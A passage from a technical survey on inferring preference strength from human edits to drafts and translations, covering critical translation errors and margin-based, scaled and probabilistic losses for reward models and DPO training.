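Factual fixes are unusual because almost everyone who knows the truth prefers the corrected version, while almost nobody else can tell which version is correct. A reader who has never heard of Mill Lane has no reason to prefer "3.5" to "35". The strength of the preference depends on what the judge knows and will do with the text, so the lorry driver, who has to act on the number, cares a lot.

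Some ways of scoring text would largely miss a factual fix. Readers who score writing quality, as in LAMP, would give a paragraph much the same score after a wrong date was corrected. MQM annotators would notice the error because they have the source text. Adequacy ratings should also reflect it, but fluency ratings would not if the sentence read naturally with the wrong date.

Editing instructions often combine factual corrections with other work. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), 25 experienced annotators edited texts by ten open models, and two lead editors checked every submission. Their instructions were to check facts where necessary, remove invented content, and improve style and fluency. The collection contains 2,187 edited texts. In a survey, editors listed factual errors among the common problems, along with inconsistent formatting, repetitive vocabulary and unnatural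 flow.

The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text, but editors changed about 70% on average. Some editors said that rewriting whole sections worked better than correcting parts of them. When an editor replaces most of the words, a corrected date adds little to the edit distance, though it may be the change that mattered most. The edit pair records only which version is preferred overall, so the factual fix and the new style get equal credit.

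Annotators could skip responses that needed no changes or too many, and the researchers discarded those responses. This leaves out the weakest preferences and perhaps some of the strongest, so such a dataset probably understates how much preference strength varies.

In the summer of 2003, forecasters at the company Weathernews corrected marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs that a program called SumTime-Mousam had drafted from numerical weather data. They made about 55,000 changes across 2,728 forecasts. Roughly 20% replaced a value, such as a wind speed or direction, 15% replaced one ordinary word with another, and the other 65% added or removed words.

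A factual fix can be as short as changing "20–25" knots to "22–27". Forecasters sometimes made such changes because they thought the numerical data was wrong, and they corrected the text without correcting the data. In those cases the program had reported its input accurately, so the edit reflected a strong preference about the forecast but no fault in how the program wrote it.

### Deletions

An editor may delete a sentence because it is wrong, repetitive or unwelcome, and the result looks the same in each case. When an editor replaces "35" with "3.5", a reader can compare the two figures, but a deleted sentence leaves no replacement that might explain the decision. Without a label from the editor, the best evidence of the reason is the surrounding text.

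Some deletions follow from other edits. For example, when a forecaster cut the phrase about the midday wind, the evening phrase had to state the wind direction that the midday phrase had supplied, and a connecting word such as "then" was no longer necessary. A program comparing the two versions finds one large cut and several small changes, although the forecaster made a single decision.

Beemo shows which kinds of text its editors shorten. The table gives the average length in tokens of the model's response, the edited version and an independent answer a person wrote for the same request.

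| Task | Model's response | Edited version | Person's own answer | Reduction by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 83 | 61 | 27 | 27% |
| Open questions | 186 | 128 | 89 | 31% |
| Summaries | 143 | 98 | 74 | 32% |
| Rewriting | 250 | 243 | 241 | 3% |
| Open-ended writing | 306 | 278 | 226 | 9% |

Editors removed around 30% of the text from answers and summaries, where extra material gets in the reader's way, and much less from rewritten and open-ended texts. This suggests that much of the deleted text was redundant rather than false, since there is no obvious reason why summaries should contain so much more false material. The edited answers were still longer than those people wrote themselves. Editors may have left in some unnecessary text because it didn't annoy them enough to remove it, which fits the idea that leaving a passage unedited sets only an upper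 limit on how much the editor disliked it.

Most of the evidence suggests that each deleted word reflects a weak preference. TER-Plus gave an extra word a small penalty for both meaning and fluency. Deleting also takes little effort. To measure the work of correcting the forecasting program's drafts, its developers counted 1 for each deleted word and 5 for each added or replaced word. If deleting a word takes a fifth of the effort, the lower bound on the value of a deletion is also a fifth as large, and edit B implies a gain of at least 2.4 units instead of 12.

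Deletions of false or harmful statements belong with the factual fixes, and other deletions show weaker preferences. Removing an invented drug from a medical summary may take one short deletion, but the doctor would very strongly prefer the corrected version. Chakrabarty and colleagues' category of redundant exposition is a good example of the weaker kind, because the writers said what was wrong with the passage. A system that learns from deletions would benefit from asking for a reason, even if the user only chooses between "wrong", "repetitive" and "not needed".

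### Rewordings and personal habit

Rewording has the widest range of causes. It may fix an ambiguous sentence, improve a clumsy one or replace one acceptable phrase with another that the editor prefers. The forecasting program always described falling wind speeds as "easing". Most forecasters accepted this, but three usually changed it to "decreasing". The program also overused "then", and many forecasters replaced it with other connecting words. Both edits replace a single common word, but the first reflects the habits of three people, while the second corrects a weakness in the drafts.

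On average, the forecasters changed 28% of the program's phrases, but individual rates ranged from 4% to 93%. The forecaster with the highest rate was one of the most experienced and took pride in well-crafted forecasts. Some forecasters left out the time at the end of a simple sentence and others kept it, so no draft could have satisfied everyone.

The forecasters corrected different drafts, so some of the variation may come from the weather they were describing. LAMP includes a better comparison, because three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made an average of 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. This range is smaller than the forecasters', but the writers had similar training and the same instruction to improve the text.

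Editors also reword text that has few errors. Fischer and Läubli gave translators a mix of machine translations and professional human translations to correct, and told them that everything came from a machine. The translators were asked to correct spelling and grammar but not style. They still changed 28% of the human segments in French and 27% in Italian, compared with 38% and 20% of the machine segments.

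In Italian, the translators changed 65 human segments but flagged wrong terms, omissions or typographical errors in at most 30. The other changed segments, at least 35, had some other problem, such as a spelling or grammatical error, or no clear problem at all. Mixing machine and human translations may also have led to some corrections. When the two used different French terms for "sole proprietorship", one translator flagged the human's term as an error and commented that the terms should match. The flag was right, because the company's terminology database listed the machine's term. But Fischer and Läubli expect that, where the database gave no term, translators would probably have marked whichever term came second as wrong, even if each source had used its own term consistently.

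The developers of the forecasting program later tested forecasts on rig staff and other regular readers. In early results, readers made fewer mistakes on comprehension questions when a forecaster selected the content and the program chose the words. They also generally preferred the program's text to a forecaster's when both described the same data. The forecasters' choices of content seem to have helped readers, but their rewording may have pleased mainly the forecasters themselves.

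This is the clearest contrast between types of edit in the evidence so far, although the results were preliminary. It also shows that preference strength is specific to a person. If a forecaster always changes "easing" to "decreasing", an assistant that writes only for that forecaster should learn this reliable preference, but one that writes for rig staff should probably ignore it.

If only one editor makes a particular substitution, and does so in every draft, it is probably a habit, but if most editors make it, the draft probably has a fault. Giving several people the same drafts before collecting ordinary edits would make this comparison fairer, because everyone would be editing identical text.

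### How reliably can people and models label the types?

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement between writers on the 50 shared paragraphs. On average, a second writer also marked 57% of the text that one writer had marked as faulty. The figure fell to 23% when the category had to match too. So when two writers objected to the same words, they gave the same reason about 40% of the time. They would have agreed about a fifth of the time if they had picked categories at random in their usual proportions.

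For example, three writers objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two labelled it a cliché and rewrote it, and the third labelled it redundant exposition and deleted it. The fault was the same, but two of the edits count as rewordings and one as a deletion. Here the edit type reflects how each writer chose to fix the problem more than how much it bothered them.

Language models did almost as well as the writers at assigning categories, mainly because the writers agreed so little. Given a few examples, the best model from 2024 scored 0.46 for finding the faulty passages, compared with the writers' 0.57. For both finding the passages and naming the category, it scored 0.21, compared with the writers' 0.23.

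Agreement is better on translation errors, where annotators have a source text to check against. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, higher than with direct assessment. These figures are not directly comparable with those for writers because the measures differ. The paper also describes a prompt that asks a language model to find major and minor errors as MQM annotators do, so nobody has to label each edit by hand.

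Simple rules are consistent but can be badly wrong. LAMP counted an edit as an insertion if it removed no characters, so changing "35" to "3.5" would be an insertion, like adding a new paragraph. The two versions of the sentence would probably also score well above a similarity threshold for preserved meaning, since all the other words are the same. That would put edit A in the same class as edit C. To label edit A correctly, a program would have to recognise that a changed number changes the claim.

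### Ranking the types by preference strength

The weights in MQM rank errors by severity, and the costs in TER-Plus rank operations by how they affect ratings of whole translations. To rank factual fixes, deletions and rewordings directly, one would need the gain from each. LAMP contains most of what such an estimate requires for its own categories. If n₁ to n₇ are the numbers of edits in the seven categories, one could fit the model

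gain = a(writer) + b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + … + b₇n₇ + error,

where a(writer) adjusts for writers who report large gains for everything. Each b estimates how much one more edit of that category adds to the score. With low agreement on the categories, some of the differences between them would shrink, because a portion of the edits labelled as clichés would be what another writer calls exposition. The writers' own scores would also need replacing with blind ones.

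The model assumes that the effects of edits add up independently, which is doubtful. Fixing the last awkward phrase in an otherwise good paragraph may be worth more than fixing one of ten. Applying the edits in random order and asking independent readers to compare the versions would test this. For factual fixes, the readers would also have to know the facts. A reader who compared the two Mill Lane notices without knowing the bridge's real limit would see no gain from edit A, and would probably score it lower than the new directions.

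## When does a small edit fix a severe error, and a large edit fix little?

In two examples from *MLQE-PE*, the rating and the edit size suggest opposite conclusions about translation quality. Both are English sentences that a neural system translated into Chinese.

One English source sentence reads "He wakes up in a cage, and enjoys rubbing the rusted bars". The system translated "bars" with the Chinese word for a bar that serves drinks, so the translation has the man rubbing a rusted pub. Raters gave this translation 33 out of 100, in the band for major mistakes. The editor changed little (HTER 0.33).

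The other sentence reads "The two battled to a standstill and eventually rendered one another comatose". The translation was stiff and literal but kept the meaning, and raters gave it 73, in the band for translations that closely preserve the source. The editor rewrote it to read more naturally, which gave an HTER of 1.00. By edit size, this faithful translation was three times as bad as the one that mentions a pub.

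Fomicheva and colleagues describe the correction to the pub sentence as replacing one word, but the editor also replaced the verb meaning "rubbing" with a near-synonym and changed the style of the full stop. Its HTER of 0.33 is above the English–Chinese average of 0.23, partly because the sentence is short. A severe one-word error adds less to the score in a longer text. Replacing one word gives an HTER of about 0.06 in a 16-word sentence, roughly the average length in the dataset, and 0.025 in the 40-word Mill Lane notice. The figure for the comatose sentence is somewhat inflated because the correction shortened the sentence.

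### Why a few characters can matter so much

Edit distance counts every word equally, but the meaning of a sentence depends much more on some words than on others. "Not" reverses a claim. Moving a decimal point one place changes a quantity tenfold. A unit sets the scale of a number, and a name identifies a particular company or person. If a translator picks the wrong sense of a word such as "bar", the whole sentence can be wrong. Because the same claim can be worded in many ways, an editor can also replace nearly every word without changing the claim.

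The table shows six cases from Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, guidelines for professional translators who mark critical errors. The faulty translations have been translated back into English, and the word counts are for the English versions.

| Source | Faulty translation | Words to change | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG releases new smartphone | Samsung releases new smartphone | 1 | Yes |
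| LG releases new smartphone | LG released new phone | 2 | No |
| Drive 20 kilometers | Drive 20 miles | 1 | Yes |
| Today it will be 0 Celsius | Today it will be 32 Fahrenheit | 2 | No |
| The meeting is at 8am | The meeting is at 8pm | 1 | Yes |
| The part number as given on the screen | The part number as given in the screen | 1 | No |

In the first two pairs of rows, the harmless change is the larger one. Changing only the unit sends a driver 12 kilometres too far, while changing both the unit and the number leaves the temperature the same. In the last pair, each correction changes one character in one word, so every version of edit distance gives them the same score.

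Scarton and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" is missing a "not", which takes one word edit to add. "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last" needs at least five word edits, although a shopper would easily understand it.

How much harm an error does depends on what the text is for. The rusted pub is a serious mistranslation, but it is unlikely to hurt anybody. Al Sharou and Specia (2022), in *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, discuss errors such as a wrong time in an appointment or a wrong currency in a contract, and consider severity an overlooked part of evaluating translations. One set of severity weights is therefore unlikely to suit every use.

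### Clinical notes and program code

Some medical rules target one-character errors. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, bars staff from writing a dose as "1.0 mg" because a reader who misses the decimal point will see 10 mg. It also bars "U" as an abbreviation for "unit" because a reader can mistake the letter for a zero. The safe versions, "1 mg" and "unit", differ from the barred ones by two or three characters.

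A long edit to a medical note may matter less than a short one. Doctors may add details out of personal style, as in the study by Moramarco and colleagues. Adding a sentence about the patient's hobbies would increase the edit distance more than correcting a tenfold error in a dose.

Small edits can matter even more in code, because a computer carries out exactly what the text says. In February 2014 Apple repaired a fault in the software that its phones used to check the identity of secure websites. The code contained the line "goto fail" twice in a row, and the second copy made the program skip the remaining checks and report success. An attacker on the same network could therefore pose as a bank. Deleting the extra line fixed the fault. By contrast, a tool that tidies the spacing in a program can alter thousands of lines without changing what the program does.

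People made these errors, but a model that drafts notes or code can make the same ones, and correcting them would take an equally small edit.

### Competitions to find critical errors

Since 2021, WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has run tasks in which a program receives a source sentence and its translation and must detect whether the translation contains a critical error. Specia's guidelines come from the 2021 task. They cover five kinds of deviation: toxic language, risks to health or safety, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers, units or dates.

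These tasks are scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and about 0 for guessing. It suits the problem because a program can't score well by labeling every translation acceptable. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking translated manuals for farm machinery, reports that the best English–German system in 2021 reached only 0.55.

The organisers changed the task in 2022. They used a program to insert five kinds of error into translations of news articles: additions, deletions, wrong names, reversed meanings and wrong numbers. In the organisers' own examples, correcting a number, a name or a reversed meaning takes one word (changing "US" back to "European", for instance). Restoring a deleted phrase takes about eight words, and removing an invented clause takes eleven. Some critical errors therefore need long edits, and those that need only short ones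 fall mostly into categories that are easy to name in advance.

The 2022 task also tested whether a general measure of translation quality detects such errors. The organisers ranked English–German translations with a program trained on human quality ratings and flagged the lowest 5.5%, the same share as contained errors. This caught 16% of the planted errors, compared with 5.5% for random flagging, and its coefficient was 0.11. A program trained on other planted errors caught 90%, with a coefficient of 0.89. In the competition, the best English–German entry without such training reached 0.56, and the best with it reached 0.96. Edit distance is therefore not the only measure with this weakness, since a program can learn to predict human ratings fairly well and still miss a changed number.

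Planted errors are probably easier to detect than real ones, because they follow a pattern that a program can learn. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on three English–German collections. Their best scores were 0.51 on the 2021 task, 0.92 on the 2022 task and 0.97 on *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), for which a language model had altered correct German sentences. The 0.51 isn't directly comparable with the 0.55 from 2021, because it comes from the development data rather than the test data. Newer models may well do better, but the large differences between collections suggest that high scores on planted errors are a poor predictor of scores on real ones.

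Some short errors are easier to catch than others. *INVAR-Agri* cites work in which simple rules find wrong numbers and units with high precision, and other work in which a strong quality-estimation model missed antonyms and removed negations. Detection should also be easier with an edit pair than with a draft alone, because the correction shows where the text changed. A program would then only have to judge whether the change affects the meaning in a way that matters.

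### How often do size and severity disagree?

The datasets for these tasks contain very different shares of critical errors, and none of the shares is an estimate for everyday use. In the 2022 English–German data, 951 of 17,280 development sentences (5.5%) contained a critical error. The organisers planted these errors and chose a small share because they believe that such errors are rare in practice, although Chopra and colleagues say that the imbalance reflects real use. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* has errors in exactly half of its sentences by design.

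The 2021 errors came from real machine translations. The accuracy figures in the paper by Chopra and colleagues imply that about 25% to 30% of the sentences in its 2021 data contain a critical error. However, many of the examples in Specia's guidelines are insults and angry messages about edited web pages, full of slang and usernames. A system that translates insurance documents would presumably make far fewer critical errors.

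For preference strength, the question is how often a severe error goes with a small edit. Someone could count these cases using the data in *MLQE-PE*, but Fomicheva and colleagues give only two examples and no count.

1. Call a draft severe if its average rating is 50 or lower, which by the rating guidelines means major mistakes or worse.
2. Call an edit small if it changes one or two words, however long the sentence is.
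3. Count the severe drafts that received small edits, and set aside those that the editor left unchanged.
4. Divide that count by the number of severe drafts, to find how many severe errors edit size would miss. Then divide it by the number of small edits, to find how risky it is to treat a small edit as trivial.

The correlations between ratings and HTER allow a rough estimate of how often badly rated drafts need little editing. If both measures follow bell-shaped distributions, the share of the worst-rated third of drafts that also falls in the least-edited third would be about 4% for Romanian–English, 17% for English–German, 25% for English–Chinese and 28% for English–Japanese. It would be 33% if ratings and edits were unrelated. The estimate is crudest for German, where most ratings are high and the worst third includes many decent translations, so the count should use a fixed rating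 instead of a third of the drafts.

A bilingual reader would need to check the sentences in the count, because some would be bad drafts that the editor only half repaired and others good drafts that the raters misjudged, as Graham and colleagues found among Spanish translations. The ratings also measure how well a translation preserves the meaning, not how much harm a mistake could do. A translation with the wrong dose but otherwise perfect wording might get a 60 from a rater who regards the dose as one slip in a good sentence, so the count would miss it.

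The 500 erroneous evaluation sentences in *SynCED-EnDe 2025* have severity ratings from 1 to 5, so anyone with the original German sentences could check whether errors made by smaller alterations got lower ratings. But a language model both inserted the errors and rated their severity, and inserted errors can't show how often real ones occur.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Averaging over many drafts cancels out random differences, but it doesn't help if edit size understates the same kind of error every time.

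Suppose two assistants each draft 1,000 notices. Assistant 1 writes stiff directions in half of its notices, and each correction takes nine word edits. Assistant 2 gets a weight limit wrong in one notice out of ten, and each correction takes one. Assistant 1 averages 4.5 word edits per notice and Assistant 2 averages 0.1, with sampling errors of about 0.14 and 0.01. A million notices would make the averages more precise, but Assistant 2 would still look 45 times better by this measure.

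If a minor error has a severity of 1 and a major error has a severity of 5, the two assistants do equal harm, averaging 0.5 per notice. If a wrong weight limit instead counts as a critical error with a severity of 10, Assistant 2 does twice as much harm as Assistant 1. In general, each type of error adds its frequency times its edit length to the average edit size, and its frequency times its severity to the average harm. The two averages rank the assistants the same way for every mix of errors only if severity is proportional to edit length.

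Although a small edit can fix a severe error, average edit size can still track overall quality. In *MLQE-PE*, average ratings and average HTER match closely across language pairs. The systems ranged from poor to good, and a poor system tends to make more errors of every kind, whether they take large or small edits to fix. Average edit size is less reliable for comparing two good systems, whose remaining errors may differ more in kind than in number.

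### Are such errors rare enough to ignore?

Some evidence suggests that short severe errors are too rare to worry about. The organisers of the 2022 task call critical errors rare, and so does *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), at least for high-quality translation systems. *The Inside Story* (2023), a study of programs that score translations, found that most of the annotated errors in its data were not critical, and its researchers had to generate critical errors artificially to get enough to study.

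Rare errors can account for much of the harm. Suppose that one correction in 20 fixes a critical error by changing one word, and the other 19 each change nine words to fix a minor error. If a critical error counts as 10 units of harm and a minor error as 1, the critical error accounts for 10 of the 29 units of harm (34%) but only one of the 172 edited words (0.6%). If critical errors made up one correction in 100, their share of the harm would fall to 9%, which is still far more than their share of the editing.

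Severe errors may also seem rarer than they are. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* notes that readers can miss critical errors when they skim a translation. A "rusted pub" is easy to notice, but an editor who doesn't know when a meeting is will find "8pm" as plausible as "8am" and leave the sentence alone. The log then shows an edit distance of zero, the same as for a perfect draft, so a count based on edit logs would leave out the errors that are hardest to notice. Annotation schemes without a critical level, like the one in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, can also hide severe errors, because a wrong dose and a clumsy mistranslation can each be recorded as one major error.

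Whether it is safe to ignore these cases depends on how the edits are used. Ignoring wrong numbers does little harm when the goal is to learn whether a user likes bullet points, or which of two fictional paragraphs a novelist would rather have written. In notices about bridges, medical notes and code, the rare short edit may matter most, so a developer who uses edit size there would need a separate check for changed numbers, units, names and negations.

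## Does telling a model how strong a preference is improve training?

Measuring preference strength is worthwhile only if models learn more from it than from the direction of each preference alone. Researchers have tested this with signals other than edits, such as annotators' ratings, scores from other models and the time people take to choose. Their results give a rough idea of how much training could gain from knowing preference strength, leaving aside the doubts about edit size as a measure of it.

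### What a margin does during training

A reward model usually learns by minimising the loss −log σ(gap), where the gap is r(preferred) − r(other). This is the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice turned into a penalty, and it is the same for a faint preference as for a strong one. The margin loss subtracts a number m, which can differ from pair to pair:

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other) − m).

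When a margin m is subtracted from the reward gap, a pair with a gap of m has the same loss as a pair with no gap has without the margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an annotator who rates one response 5 out of 5 and the other 2, so m is 3.

How much a pair contributes to each training step depends on the gradient, the rate at which its loss falls as the gap widens. For the margin loss, that rate is σ(m − gap). The table shows this rate for a pair at different stages of learning.

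| Gap so far | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A pair with a gap of 3 barely affects the model without a margin, but with a margin of 3 it affects the model as much as an unlearned pair does without one. A margin therefore gives strong preferences more influence, and for longer. This influence shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the margin isn't a target at which the pair stops affecting the model.

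When judges disagree, the minority's preferences limit the gap between the two texts' scores. Suppose 90% of judges prefer y₁, 10% prefer y₂, and all of them give the same strength label. The plain loss produces a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% majority under the Bradley–Terry model. A margin of 1 raises the gap to 3.1, and a margin of 3 raises it to 5.1, which would mean that more than 99% of judges prefer y₁. Margins can thus help a reward model separate good texts from bad ones while making its scores a worse guide to what share of people would prefer one text over another.

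### Llama 2 adds a margin and Llama 3 removes it

Meta used the margin loss to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, in which annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. The researchers tried a small and a large set of margins for the model that scored helpfulness. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred.

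| Annotators' label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

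The margin raised average accuracy by about half a point. It helped most on pairs with a clear winner, by up to 1.6 points. The small margin also raised accuracy by half a point on pairs whose margin was zero, so part of the overall gain may be variation between training runs. Still, Meta's researchers argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chatbot, which would make the average a poor summary.

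In the column without a margin, accuracy rises from 54.5% on the weakest preferences to 79.1% on the strongest, although that model never received the strength labels. It could have learned some of the strength from the direction of the preferences alone, because the gap between its scores grows for kinds of pairs where most preferences go the same way and stays small where they go both ways.

As a side effect, the margin pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, especially when it was large, much as the example with the 90% majority would suggest. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning, the stage in which the chatbot trains on these scores, can be sensitive to such shifts. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise concludes that the best margin is large enough to separate good responses from bad ones but small enough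 not to over-penalise subtle differences. It proposes setting margins from the reward model's own confidence, which is cheaper than asking people.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the next generation of models dropped the margin because its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that a model can learn how strong a preference is from which responses people prefer across similar pairs, and more data contains more of these pairs. Another is that strong preferences had become rarer. *Llama 2* reports that as its chatbots improved, annotators chose "negligibly better or unsure" much more often, and those pairs have no margin.

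For some prompts in Llama 3's training data, annotators edited the response they had chosen to improve it, which ranked the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. The reward model was trained only on this order, so a one-word fix counted as much as a rewritten page. Meta also filtered out pairs of similar responses, which is still a crude use of preference strength because each pair is either kept or dropped.

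The textbook notes that developers usually reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected response, and that using the size of the preference has improved some models but has not become standard.

### Giving strong preferences more weight

A margin in reward units assumes that one step on the annotators' scale is worth a certain gap in reward, and nobody knows how large that gap should be. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, avoid this assumption by moving m outside the logarithm:

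−m · log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)).

They call this the scaled Bradley–Terry loss. It has the same effect as including a pair m times in the training data. With m = 3, the pull on a pair is 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 0.02 at a gap of 5, compared with 0.88 and 0.12 for a margin of 3. A strong pair therefore affects training a lot until the model has learned it, and very little afterwards. If 90% of judges prefer the same response and all judges give the same strength label, the gap settles at 2.2, as it does with the plain loss, because scaling strengthens both sides equally.

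To compare the losses, Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators judge whether one response in each pair was slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. These labels set m to 1, 2 or 3. Agreement on them was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart, and dropped another 22% where the average was near zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised agreement to 0.88.

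The researchers tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the better response higher, averaged over four categories. One set of models started from an ordinary language model with 70 billion parameters, and another from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The researchers also used the three losses to train a chatbot directly with DPO, and the last three columns give its results on tests judged by a language model.

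| Loss | RewardBench | RewardBench, starting from the rating model | MT-Bench after DPO | AlpacaEval after DPO | Arena Hard after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

In the first column, the margin did not change the overall RewardBench score, while scaling raised it by 1.2 points. Scaling helped with safety and with telling a great response from a good one, but the plain loss was best on reasoning (97.9, against 96.0 for scaling and 94.8 for the margin). In the second column, only the scaled loss improved on the rating model it started from, which had scored 93.0.

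The rating model, which learned from individual ratings of each response, did about as well as the model trained on preferences with the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little, provided that training uses the magnitudes.

For the chatbots, the choice of loss made little difference. The AlpacaEval scores differ by less than their standard error of about 1.7 points, and all three versions scored below the original model's 55.7 on Arena Hard. Replacing DPO with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores, raised the Arena Hard score to 85.0. At least in this experiment, the training method mattered far more than telling the model how strong each preference was.

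The same project has kept the scaled loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used it for its conventional reward models, citing the earlier comparison.

### An offset for DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it does have an implicit reward. For a response y, this is

r̂(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a setting that controls how far the two may drift apart. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. The DPO loss is the plain loss with r̂ in place of r, so it also ignores strength.

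*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a margin, called an offset, to the DPO loss. The paper shows that if a judge perceives each reward with random noise of a type that leads to the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that y₁ seems better than y₂ by more than Δ is σ(gap − Δ). Training with an offset of Δ therefore fits the observation "at least Δ better". Like the effort of an edit, the offset gives a lower bound on the strength of a preference, so a preference with a small offset could still be strong.

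In their experiments, the offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores, so it is negative when the difference is less than 1. In one test, GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, had to write positive film reviews. A classifier gave negative reviews a score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones a score between 1.5 and 2. A positive and a negative review thus had an offset between 0 and 0.69, while two positive or two negative reviews had an offset below −0.69. The method required only a slightly larger gap between the responses than DPO did for strong preferences, and its main effect was to give weak preferences less weight in training.

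Amini and colleagues judged the trained models by their reward and by how far they had moved from the original model, since a model can raise its reward by drifting into odd text. They then looked at the models that no other model beat on both measures. For film reviews, the offset method produced 100%, 66% and 100% of these models with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 training pairs. In a second test, on reducing toxicity, it produced all of the unbeaten models with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and cut toxicity almost by half while DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the offset method's share fell to 57% as DPO caught up.

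These tests are close to a best case for using preference strength, because the classifier that set the offsets also scored the finished models, so by the test's standard the signal had no error. A third test, on summaries of Reddit posts, used people's quality scores on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods for 100 posts at each of five settings for how randomly the model chose its words. The offset method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time, an average of about 54%. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly different from 50%.

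### Turning strength into a probability

A different response to the problem is to change what the model should aim for. The plain loss treats every recorded preference as certain, and certainty corresponds to an infinite gap. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, replace certainty with a probability that depends on the difference in quality, q:

p = σ(γ · q).

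The number γ converts quality points into reward. If γ were 0.5, a response rated 8 should beat one rated 6 about 73% of the time, and a response rated 9 should beat one rated 1 about 98% of the time. The loss combines both outcomes:

−p · log σ(gap) − (1 − p) · log σ(−gap).

The pull on the pair is now p − σ(gap), which reaches zero when the gap equals γ · q. If the gap grows larger, the pull becomes negative and narrows it. A weak preference therefore trains the model to give the two responses similar rewards, which a small margin cannot do.

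Kim and colleagues trained versions of Gemma, an open model from Google, on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, preference strength came from GPT-4's ratings of each response from 1 to 10, and in SHP it came from Reddit users' votes on replies. The table shows average scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 160 conversations that GPT-4 grades.

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | With probabilities |
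|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 2 billion parameters, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 7 billion parameters, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Including preference strength helped most with the Reddit votes, where DPO made the larger model worse than it was before. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier than GPT-4's. A close vote between two replies is weak evidence of which is better, and this method lets the model treat it as such. On GPT-4's ratings, the gain was small for the larger model and almost zero for the smaller one. On RewardBench, both sizes gained two to three points overall, but the larger model lost 2.6 points on safety.

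Some of this gain might come from having a finite target, whatever its value. A method called IPO partly tests this because it aims for the same gap in every pair. It scored only 6.50 with the larger model and GPT-4's ratings, well below DPO, so the differences between pairs probably matter. But IPO also uses a different loss formula, which may explain some of its poor result.

Such targets can also be combined with a margin. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference with a group of reward models, then looked at the strongest ones separately. With ordinary training, the model fitted these quickly while its performance on new pairs got worse. A margin alone added little because the gaps were already large. Less certain targets slowed the overfitting, and combining them with a margin worked particularly well. On the full dataset, where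 many gaps were small, a margin did help.

### Comparing two preferences

All of these methods need a number for each preference, and people are not very consistent with numbers. Two annotators may agree that a response is better and still disagree about whether it is "better" or "much better". Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a simpler question, which is whether one preference is stronger than another. If somebody says that the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

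r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

The gap of the weaker pair can then serve as the margin for the stronger one. The model calculates this gap during training, so the margin is continuous and nobody has to specify it. Each training step treats the weaker gap as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference between C and D. The researchers also keep the margin between 0 and 10 and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model, because the loss was unstable without these measures.

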